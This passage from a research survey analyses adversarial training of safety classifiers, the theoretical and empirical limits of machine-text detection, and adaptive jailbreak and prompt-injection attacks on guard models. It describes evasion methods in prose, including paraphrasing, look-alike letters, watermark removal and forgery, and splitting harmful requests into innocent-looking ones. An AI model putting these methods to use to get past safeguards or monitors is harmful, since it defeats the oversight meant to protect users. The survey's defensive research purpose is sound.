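| Outcome | Attacks from early rounds | Attacks of a kind not used in training | Effort to find the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Work again after later repairs | Work | Stays about the same |
| Progress at rising attack cost | Stay blocked | Work less and less often | Keeps rising |
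| Convergence | Succeed at a constant rate | Do no better than known attacks | Stops changing |

Dalvi and colleagues' spam game cycled, with senders returning to old camouflage words. Convergence means that neither side can gain by changing its strategy, which isn't necessarily the best outcome for the defender. The five-form game, for example, converges with 40% of the spam getting through.

A training loop can also appear to converge because its own attacker has stopped finding new attacks. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a program that collects, combines and refines ways of disguising harmful requests. They ran it against four language models from two earlier projects, which had trained each model in alternation with an evolving attacker. The new program got 92% to 100% of harmful requests through, with at most 60 queries per request and averages of about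 3 to 21. These models refuse requests themselves instead of relying on a separate detector, but a detector trained against one attacker also needs to be tested against a different one.

### Old attacks after later repairs

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three rounds with human attackers. They started with a classifier trained to recognise offensive language on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Once there were 1,000 of these, the team retrained the classifier on all the data so far and started the next round. From the second round on, a message had to be marked safe by both the original classifier and the latest one.

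The team set aside 100 offensive messages from each round for testing and mixed them with 900 harmless ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which reflect both the share of offensive messages caught and the share of flagged messages that are offensive. A perfect score is 100.

| Test messages | Original classifier | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
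| Round 2 attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

The zeros follow from the rules, which had workers submit only messages that those classifiers had missed. The other scores show that later repairs barely weakened the protection against earlier attacks, but that protection was already incomplete. The final classifier had trained on about 800 offensive messages from round 3 and still scored only 59.9 on others from the same round.

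One result is weak evidence of cycling. All the round 3 messages fooled the classifier from repair 2, but the one from repair 1 caught some of them, so the newer version had lost some of the older one's coverage. The evidence is weak because two networks trained differently will always disagree on some inputs, and the test had only 100 such messages. The score on ordinary Wikipedia comments also fell by about five points over the three repairs.

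Extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Dinan and colleagues trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. It scored 68.6, 31.8 and 13.7 on the attacks from the three rounds. The attacks relied less on obvious insults. Swear words appeared in 18% of the messages written without a classifier to beat but in under 3% of the attacks, which more often used negation, figures of speech or cultural knowledge.

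*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* has a longer record from a commercial product. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a safety classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese company Sangfor runs in front of its customers' language models. Between April and June 2026 the company repaired it against a series of new threats. Staff confirmed each threat, and software then generated about 4,000 training examples, selected the useful ones and retrained the classifier. The paper follows six of these threats, three of them disguises and three of them harmful topics that the classifier had never learned. Its F1 scores were as follows:

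| Threat, in order of repair | Original version | Just before its own repair | Just after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
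| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

No threat came back after its repair. F1 also counts false alarms, and the average score on six general benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8, so the classifier learned to cover six more threats without getting noticeably worse elsewhere. The five-form game is too pessimistic about this, at least for six threats. Ming and colleagues retrain from the same base model each time on all the data they have kept, so a new repair never overwrites an old one. But their test sets were fixed, so the final scores don't show how the classifier would do against someone searching for new ways to use an old disguise.

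DARWIN's test of its own classifier comes closer to that. Qi and colleagues trained a safety classifier, which they call a guard, in alternation with their attacker. They saved both at seven stages, as the attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200, and ran every saved attacker against every saved guard. Running one attacker against all the guards measures the guards' progress alone. Testing only pairs from the same stage can't do this, because the attacker's success rate may fall when the guard improves or when the attacker stops improving. If an early attacker did better against a late guard than against an earlier one, that would show cycling.

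Later guards resisted earlier attackers better. These attackers could adapt to the guard's answers over 60 queries, so this is stronger evidence than a test on a fixed list of old prompts would give. The attackers also improved. The attacker saved at 150 strategies got 84% of harmful requests past the guard saved at 50 strategies. For each success, a separate language model checked that the disguised request still had its original purpose.

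DARWIN also shows how easily a developer can block old attacks by blocking more harmless requests too. The guard was trained on both harmful and harmless requests, with some of the harmless ones disguised in the same ways. When Qi and colleagues removed all the harmless examples from training, the guard caught more harmful prompts, but on one test of harmless requests, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 20% to 75%.

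### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Repairs at Sangfor did much less against threats the classifier hadn't trained on. Five repairs raised its score on requests written in mathematical notation by only 11 points, and one round of training on that threat then added 28. Earlier repairs raised its scores on the other later threats by three to nine points.

These figures probably understate how well repairs carry over. The classifier was repaired against a threat only if that threat was getting past it, so the table would omit any threats that earlier repairs had already stopped. Repairs also worked well on new versions of the same disguise. Ming and colleagues reproduced a published attack for each of the three disguises, and the final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on these attacks, though none had been used in training.

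Qi and colleagues grouped attacks by how they work rather than how they are worded, and excluded whole families from training. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests. The success rate fell from 54% against the guard saved after training on 50 strategies to 26% against the one saved after 200. When the attacker developed its strategies without using the guard's answers, the rate fell only to 38%, and with a fixed collection of 50 strategies it was 49%. Training on a growing variety of attacks therefore improved protection against unfamiliar ones. But the test was static, with the same prompts for every guard, and an attacker who adapted those strategies to the latest guard could well succeed more than 26% of the time.

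In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran far more rounds on a much smaller problem. Their model predicted whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Crowdworkers earned a bonus for statements that fooled the model but that other workers labelled correctly. The team used only ten paragraphs and ran 20 rounds of 550 statements each, so they could approximate what years of attack and repair might do on a larger task. One group of workers attacked a model that the team retrained after every round, a second attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements without a model to fool.

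The team tested the models on about 980 statements that researchers had written without a model in mind. For the first four rounds, training on the third group's ordinary statements gave the best accuracy. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It also did better than the model trained on attacks against the unchanging model. This is good evidence that many rounds teach a model something beyond the attacks, and that one or two rounds may be too few to show it. But the test statements weren't attacks, so the 26% improvement is weak evidence of robustness to the next attacker.

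Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off. Workers could still fool the updated model in the final round, even though the setting was very favorable to the defender, with only ten paragraphs to cover. One statement that fooled the model said that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which followed from a paragraph about his family.

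The board game Go is a favorable setting for a different reason. Its rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a "cyclic" attack on KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. The attack exploits KataGo's errors in evaluating groups of stones that form a ring. It worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move, and a member of the research team learned to win with it without a computer's help.

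KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found variants of the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained that attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo from May 2023. Versions from December 2023 and May 2024 had more than twice as much of this defensive training, but newly trained attackers beat them too, and a human expert could again reproduce the attacks.

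A fraction of a percent of the training games may have been too little, but it was enough to stop the original attacker. A developer who had tested only with that attacker would have thought the problem solved.

### The effort needed to find the next failure

A detector that still fails may be much safer than before if its failures have become hard to find. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) measured how long it took to find them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier would miss, and the team retrained it on what they found. Contractors with a software tool to help them needed 13 minutes to find a failure before this training and 26 minutes after it.

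Doubling the time an attacker needs is real progress, but 26 minutes still isn't much of an obstacle. If each further campaign of attack and repair doubled the time again, it would take seven more before an attack took longer than a 40-hour working week, and one doubling is little reason to expect that to continue. Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive about fairly weak results, and that the classifier had fallen well short of the original aim of letting no injuries through. The classifier also produced understandable false positives. In one story, a character had already cut himself by accident, and the classifier rejected a continuation in which he said it didn't hurt and went on practising.

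The other human experiments suggest the same thing, though their measurements are less precise. Dinan and colleagues report that workers' average scores fell with each round, but part of that fall may be because the rules required workers in later rounds to fool two classifiers at once. Wallace and colleagues made a better comparison, between an updated model and an unchanging one. Over the 20 rounds, workers fooled the updated model less and less often, while the success rate against the unchanging model stayed roughly constant, so the decline wasn't due to tired or careless workers.

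These results best fit a pattern of steady progress, in which successful attacks take more and more work to find. Developers seem able to avoid cycling by keeping the old attacks in the training data, but none of the experiments reached a point where attackers had nothing left to find. How much more work attacks take is much less certain, because only Redwood's experiment measured working time, and it did so in 2022 with human attackers. An automated attacker can make the same number of attempts for far less money, so a figure in minutes of human work goes out of date quickly.

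An operator can also gain by repairing faster. Sangfor's system took about 16 hours for most repairs and closed 14 of 15 threats in two months. Staff had to take over the other one, which used a language with little training data. At 16 hours each, the 14 repairs would take about 15% of the two months if none overlapped. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, which would have taken up 38% to 86% of the same period. Those percentages leave out the time before anyone notices a threat, which faster retraining does not shorten.

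## Detecting machine-made text and images

In one version of the arms race, theory predicts that the detector ends up useless. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from a collection of real ones. The team compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

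Let p(x) be the probability of image x among real images and q(x) its probability among generated ones. The discriminator's output D(x) should make the following quantity as large as possible, while the generator tries to make it small:

E[log D(x)] over real images + E[log(1 − D(x))] over generated images.

For a fixed generator, image x contributes p log D + q log(1 − D). The slope of this in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

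D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones therefore gets 0.75. If the generator matches the distribution of real images exactly, D* is 1/2 for every image, so even the best discriminator does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the generator's unique best outcome. Training reaches it if the generator can produce any distribution and the discriminator reaches its optimum after every small update to the generator.

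Real networks don't meet those conditions. As *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, training can cycle, or the generator can collapse into producing only a few kinds of image. An output of 1/2 may also just mean that this discriminator is weak, and a new detector might easily tell the real images from the generated ones.

### How overlap limits a detector

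The same reasoning applies to text. Let p now be the distribution of texts that people write and q the distribution of texts from a language model. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart they are:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. Suppose people write 30% of their essays in a plain style, 40% in a mixed one and 30% in an ornate one, while a model writes 50%, 30% and 20% in those styles. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.2.

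A detector that flags some set of texts catches a share TPR of the machine texts and wrongly flags a share FPR of the human ones. The gap between TPR and FPR is the sum of q − p over the flagged texts. It is largest when the detector flags exactly the texts with q > p, and then it equals TV. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on machine texts and on human texts, therefore has a ceiling:

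(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 ≤ (1 + TV) / 2.

In the example, the best detector flags every plain essay. It correctly classifies 50% of the machine essays and 70% of the human ones, for an average accuracy of 60%.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar ceiling for AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Since TPR can never exceed FPR + TV, or 1, averaging that limit over all false positive rates gives

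AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Best balanced accuracy | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to anyone who uses a detector to accuse people. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 may miss half of all machine text at a false positive rate of 1%.

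Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that reliable detection will become harder. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A detector sees one text and must decide from that text alone who wrote it.
2. No detector can do better than TV allows.
3. As language models improve, they imitate people more closely, so TV shrinks.
4. The best possible detector therefore gets worse.

The second step is a theorem. The first and third are assumptions about the world, and both are open to challenge.

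### Longer texts and more texts

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) disputed the first assumption. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent draws from one source, the TV between collections rises toward 1 as the collections grow, however small it is for a single post. The number of posts needed grows like 1/TV², so halving the TV for a single post roughly quadruples the number needed.

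A detector that is right 60% of the time on each post, whether a person or a machine wrote it, can do better by taking a majority vote across posts from the same author. If its errors are independent, it is right about 85% of the time with 25 posts and 98% with 100. More posts help the detector, just as more attempts help an attacker.

The independence assumption is again the weak point. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences, where detection requires more text. A longer text can't make the best detector worse, but Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that it may not reduce the error to zero. Suppose a model writes 80% of its essays exactly as a person would and leaves an obvious trace in the other 20%. TV is then at most 0.2, however long the essays are. Twenty separate essays are much better evidence than one long essay, because there is a 99%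 chance that at least one contains a trace.

In experiments with GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama models, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of several detectors rose from about 50% to about 90% as texts got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but it still improved with length. In another test, a simple classifier scored 73% with one text and 97% with two. If scores were normally distributed, a second independent text would raise 73% only to about 81%, so something else in the experiment probably contributed to the increase.

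### Do language models approach human writing?

Sadasivan and colleagues offer thin evidence for their third step, and they concede that the assumption is hard to test. In one experiment, small networks learned an invented language with texts of only three tokens (units, such as words or parts of words, that a language model produces one at a time). The larger of these networks came closer to the language's true distribution. In the other experiment, text from larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web pages used for comparison. Neither experiment tested the chat models that most people now use.

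A language model first learns to predict human text, which pushes q toward p. Developers then train chat models to give answers that users like, and this may push q away again. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with over six million machine-made texts, compared three models before and after this second stage. At a false positive rate of 5%, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 29% of texts from the plain version of Mistral 7B and 96% from its chat version. Originality, another commercial detector, caught 71% and 96%.

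Human writing also has no single distribution. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, but so does careful writing in a second language. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays were now partly machine-written.

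Treating predictable wording as a sign of machine authorship is an example of causal Goodhart, because such wording also has other causes. Detectors don't inevitably penalize non-native writers. One team built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam and reported near-perfect results, with no sign of such a penalty. But a large total variation distance between a model's text and human text in general is little evidence of how likely a particular group of writers is to be wrongly flagged.

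### Paraphrases and other disguises

A person who wants to pass off machine text as human can deliberately reduce TV. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to rewrite whole paragraphs, using pairs of English translations of the same novel. They set every detector to a false positive rate of 1% and rewrote each text once. DetectGPT, then a well-known method, detected 70.3% of GPT-2 texts before rewriting and 4.6% after. By an automatic measure, 94% of the rewritten texts kept their meaning.

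That attack was static because it didn't use the detectors' output. Sadasivan and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, in which the attacker makes ten paraphrases and keeps the one that the detector scores lowest. At a false positive rate of 1%, one of OpenAI's trained detectors caught all of the GPT-2 texts before paraphrasing, about 92% after one paraphrase, and 80% after the best of ten. The paraphraser was small, so a stronger one might have evaded detection more often.

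The attacks in *RAID* are simpler still. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets one try. The table gives the share of machine texts that four of its twelve detectors caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | No attack | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
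| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% |

The look-alike attack replaces some letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same to a reader. Originality caught almost no machine-made text under this attack, while GPTZero was barely affected. Paraphrasing made Originality more accurate. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use would therefore have trouble choosing an attack, but one who can query the detector needs only a few tries to find out which to use. RADAR, whose developers used adversarial training, had no severe weakness among these attacks, but it caught less than the two best detectors even on unaltered text.

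Ordinary generation settings reduced detection as much as deliberate attacks did. The detector Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote when it always picked the most probable next word. It caught only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random word choice and a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words.

A detector's operator could undo the look-alike attack by converting the swapped characters back before scoring the text. But developers can tune detectors to any published test set, so Dugan and colleagues keep some of the benchmark's labels private.

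### Fakes in circulation

Images, audio and video have a similar gap between published results and use. Most test sets contain fakes that researchers made themselves with a few known methods. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, instead collected material that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or sent to a detection service called TrueMedia.org during 2024. It includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. They tested three public detectors for each medium:

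| Medium | Average AUROC on the detectors' original test sets | Average AUROC on material from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Most of these detectors performed close to chance. The makers of the fakes hadn't necessarily tried to evade them, so much of the drop in accuracy is probably due to distribution shift. The videos included new kinds of fakes made with diffusion models, the technology behind many recent image and video generators. Accuracy on these was about 21 points lower, but retraining the detectors on part of the new material narrowed the gap to about 5 points.

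Retraining also helped overall, but the best public detectors still reached only 75% accuracy on video, 86% on audio and less than 70% on images. The best commercial ones reached 78%, 89% and 82%. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. That estimate is rough because it is based on how often their own labellers agreed, and people who agree can still make the same mistake.

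People sent in material that they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than a random sample of what circulates. The labels for some audio clips also depended partly on commercial detectors, which inflates those detectors' audio results. Even retrained detectors missed 26 percentage points more of the fake audio when it had background music, which an attacker could easily add.

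### Current text detectors

Text detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, especially in their false positive rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both classified all 400 correctly. However, the human texts came from the public *RAID* collection, which the detectors' developers may have used. The false positive rate could also still be above 1%, even with no errors on 200 human texts.

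*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a larger and harder test of Pangram. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, a rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%). But it labelled many abstracts fully human when a language model had rewritten them, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. This share depended strongly on the version of the model.

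Whether a flag is good evidence depends on how common machine text is. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-made essays. If 1% of essays are machine-made, only 16% of the essays it flags are machine-made. A detector with Pangram's error rates does far better. If 100 of 10,000 abstracts were machine-rewritten, it would flag about 67 of them and two of the human ones, so 97% of its flags would be right. At the upper end of the confidence interval for its false positive rate, it would wrongly flag 11 human abstracts, and 86% of its flags would be right.

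These results also give a lower bound on TV, because TPR − FPR can never exceed it. A detector that catches two thirds of rewritten abstracts and flags almost no human ones shows that TV was at least about 0.65 for those two collections. For unedited text from the models in *Synthetic Sources?*, TV must have been close to 1. Language models have become much more capable since GPT-2, but their default writing is still easy to tell from the human writing in these tests. The third step of the impossibility argument therefore hasn't come true so far for people who use a model's default writing.

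Low false positive rates also depend on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low rates for GPTZero's "AI" label, but they rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted. The study couldn't measure misses because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 articles Pangram had labelled as machine-made, GPTZero classed 108 as human, so one of the two detectors was wrong about each of those 108.

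Vendors report better figures than these. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collected their claims. For example, Pangram's maker claimed 99.98% accuracy on machine text, and GPTZero's claimed a 0.08% false positive rate. The paper also collected guarantees of evasion from companies that sell "humanizers", which rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. Both sets of claims are marketing, and they can't all be true of the same texts.

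Good detectors are also becoming cheaper. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the strongest commercial language models match specially trained detectors, with near-zero false positive rates on 9,687 human-written documents. One of these models, Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. That price makes detection affordable for teachers, but also for someone who wants to test ten drafts and submit the one with the lowest score.

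### Watermarks and stored copies

A provider can watermark its model's text to make it easier to detect. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method in 2023. It uses a secret function of the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model then picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone who knows the function can count the green tokens.

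If each list holds half the vocabulary, a human text of 300 tokens will contain about 150 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 9. The chance of it containing 200 or more is about four in a billion, provided the tokens behave like independent coin tosses. The lists are random, so a plain or predictable style shouldn't raise the count.

Watermarking helps the detector by having the generator mark its own output. Better imitation would normally shrink the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human-made content, p, and machine-made content, q, but the watermark keeps q away from p in a way that only someone with the secret can detect. The bound on detector performance still holds, but it doesn't rule out accurate detection when TV is large.

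An attacker can bring the total variation distance (TV) back down by having a second, unwatermarked model rewrite the text. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this on text from a watermarked model with 13 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 99.8% to between 55% and 81% after one rewrite, depending on the paraphraser, and to below 20% after five. Rewriting sometimes degraded the content, and human raters judged that about 70% of one paraphraser's versions preserved it well. The watermark was harder to remove from longer texts.

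An attacker can also forge a watermark. The same team queried a watermarked model a million times and worked out approximate green lists for 181 common words. People then used the lists to write texts that the detector scored above real watermarked text nearly every time. Someone could use this method to make offensive text look as if it came from a company's model.

These results concern one scheme from 2023 and fairly small models, and later watermarks may hold up better. A more basic limit is that watermarks work only for models whose providers use them. Anyone can switch to a model without one, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

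Krishna and colleagues proposed another form of cooperation, in which the provider stores everything its model writes and searches those records for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. With 15 million stored texts and a false positive rate of 1%, this method caught 97% of paraphrased book passages and 80% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style ones. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to this method, which relies on a record of what the model wrote and so would work even if the model wrote exactly like a person.

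Detection by searching a store of the model's past outputs also has weaknesses. Sadasivan and colleagues cut detection to below about 60% with five rounds of paraphrasing. They also showed that a teacher could frame a student by asking the model to paraphrase the student's own essay. The store would then hold a close match, and the search would flag the original as machine-made. Keeping every conversation is also a serious privacy problem.

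### Imitation and preserved harm

Dugan and colleagues argue that machine authorship used to be a useful proxy for harmful text, but that much machine text is now legitimate. They recommend detecting harmful elements directly, such as abuse or misinformation. Safety classifiers do something closer to this, and the bound on detecting machine text doesn't directly apply to them.

A student who wants a machine-written essay to look human can paraphrase it. Paraphrasing changes the wording, which the detector relies on, but mostly keeps the meaning, so the student loses little. If the model wrote exactly as people do, the total variation distance between its text and human text would be zero, and no detector could tell them apart.

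An attacker who wants a model's help with making a weapon can't evade detection by matching p, the distribution of harmless requests. If q, the distribution of the attacker's requests, matched p, the attacker would be asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and would learn nothing about weapons. A successful attack has to include something harmful somewhere in the exchange. If harm is a property of the text itself, no text belongs to both distributions, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the bound allows a perfect detector.

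Knowing that a perfect classifier exists doesn't help anyone build one. As with the two spheres in the geometric arguments, trained classifiers can still make errors, and attackers can look for those errors, for example by writing requests in code or in an unusual language. Better attackers won't necessarily make detection impossible eventually, though, because a disguise that removes the harm also removes the attacker's reason for using it.

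Harmful and harmless requests can look identical when harm depends on who is asking. A toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same question in the same words, and no detector can tell them apart from that text alone. An attacker may also split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. The operator then needs evidence from outside the message, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's identity, just as detecting machine-made text can require a stored copy or a watermark to add evidence that the wording lacks.

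TV can be high for the population as a whole even when an attacker's requests look exactly like those of a few honest users. If questions like the toxicologist's make up 0.1% of honest requests and an attacker asks nothing else, TV is at least 0.999. The operator can block all such questions at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the honest requests it blocks would all come from specialists like the toxicologist, much as the errors of the early text detectors fell on non-native writers.

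## How safety classifiers for language models have fared

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks often get past that training. Several companies therefore also run safety classifiers, which block requests and answers that the model would let through. An attacker has to keep something harmful in the exchange, so a good enough classifier could in principle catch most attacks. Since 2025, researchers have attacked enough of these classifiers to show how far they fall short of that.

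### Where the classifiers sit

An operator can put a classifier in four places:

| Classifier | What it reads | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request, before the model answers | Has no information about the answer |
| Output | The answer, while the model writes it | Has no information about the request, which may be what makes the answer harmful |
| Exchange | The request and the answer together | Takes more computation if it is a large model |
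| Activation probe | Numbers that the model computes internally as it reads and writes | Needs access to the model's internals |

Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so an output classifier has to work before the answer is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system built at the AI company Anthropic that scores the unfinished answer after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

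Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow lists of common medicines and explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises them, and the classifiers train on the results. The rules about harmless content keep the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

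Constitutional Classifiers cover a few very dangerous subjects. Other products, usually called guard models, cover broad categories such as violence, fraud and self-harm. Other filters detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page for another person's AI model to follow.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They criticised most inventors of such defences for testing them on a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. They considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

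The team used four families of attack. One follows the model's gradients, one trains a language model to write better attacks, one repeatedly varies the attacks that come closest to working, and one relies on people, for which the team held an online contest with over 500 participants. The attackers' access ranged from full knowledge of a model's parameters to seeing only its answers, and the automated attacks had plenty of computing power. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work.

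| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% on all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% on three, 71% on one |
| Checks that depend on a secret | 2 | 95% on one, and every test on the other |

The papers that introduced most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. One of the specially trained models, for example, failed against only 2% of the attacks in a standard collection, but against 96% of those that Nasr's team tailored to it.

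Of the defenses tested, the four filters are the most similar to the safety classifiers that companies use. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacking program received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a real operator could withhold. People in the contest still got 123 injections through under the strictest setting. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also flag a lot of harmless text.

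On a subset of the tests that both programs and people attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. The contestants' figure counts a test as beaten if any one of them beat it, so it doesn't imply that a typical contestant was better than the program. This distinction hardly matters to a defender, because anyone can attack a public product.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by these numbers, since they tested each one under the conditions its inventors had used. The results also should not be applied directly to the classifiers that guard the largest models, because three of the four filters are small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. In addition, the team deliberately measured only whether a well-equipped attacker could break each defence, not how hard it was to break. They accept that filters are worth having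 against unsophisticated attackers.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Guard models often score much higher on published test sets than on new requests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some of the models were trained on the public prompts.

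The scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable, because harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set (500 prompts) but only 7% of the new one (10 prompts). A guard that approved everything would therefore score 38% and 7%, without having memorised anything. But the different shares of harmless prompts can't explain the whole gap. Even if Qwen3Guard got every harmless public prompt right, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones. It can't have caught more than 36% of the harmful prompts in the new set, so its detection rate fell by at least 49 points.

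The new prompts were also subtler than most of the public ones, so some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. With only 145 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points. The result is good evidence that public scores poorly predict how a guard will handle a new kind of request, but weaker evidence of why. Similarly, Sangfor's classifier in 2026 scored well on general benchmarks but lower on most new threats until the company repaired it.

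Given certain prompts, two of the ten guards also wrote harmful content themselves instead of classifying the request, a failure that accuracy scores don't capture. One of them was the Granite model that had handled new prompts best. This can happen because these guards are language models that developers have retrained for classification.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers have the longest public record of any safeguard of this kind, and people have attacked several versions of them for money.

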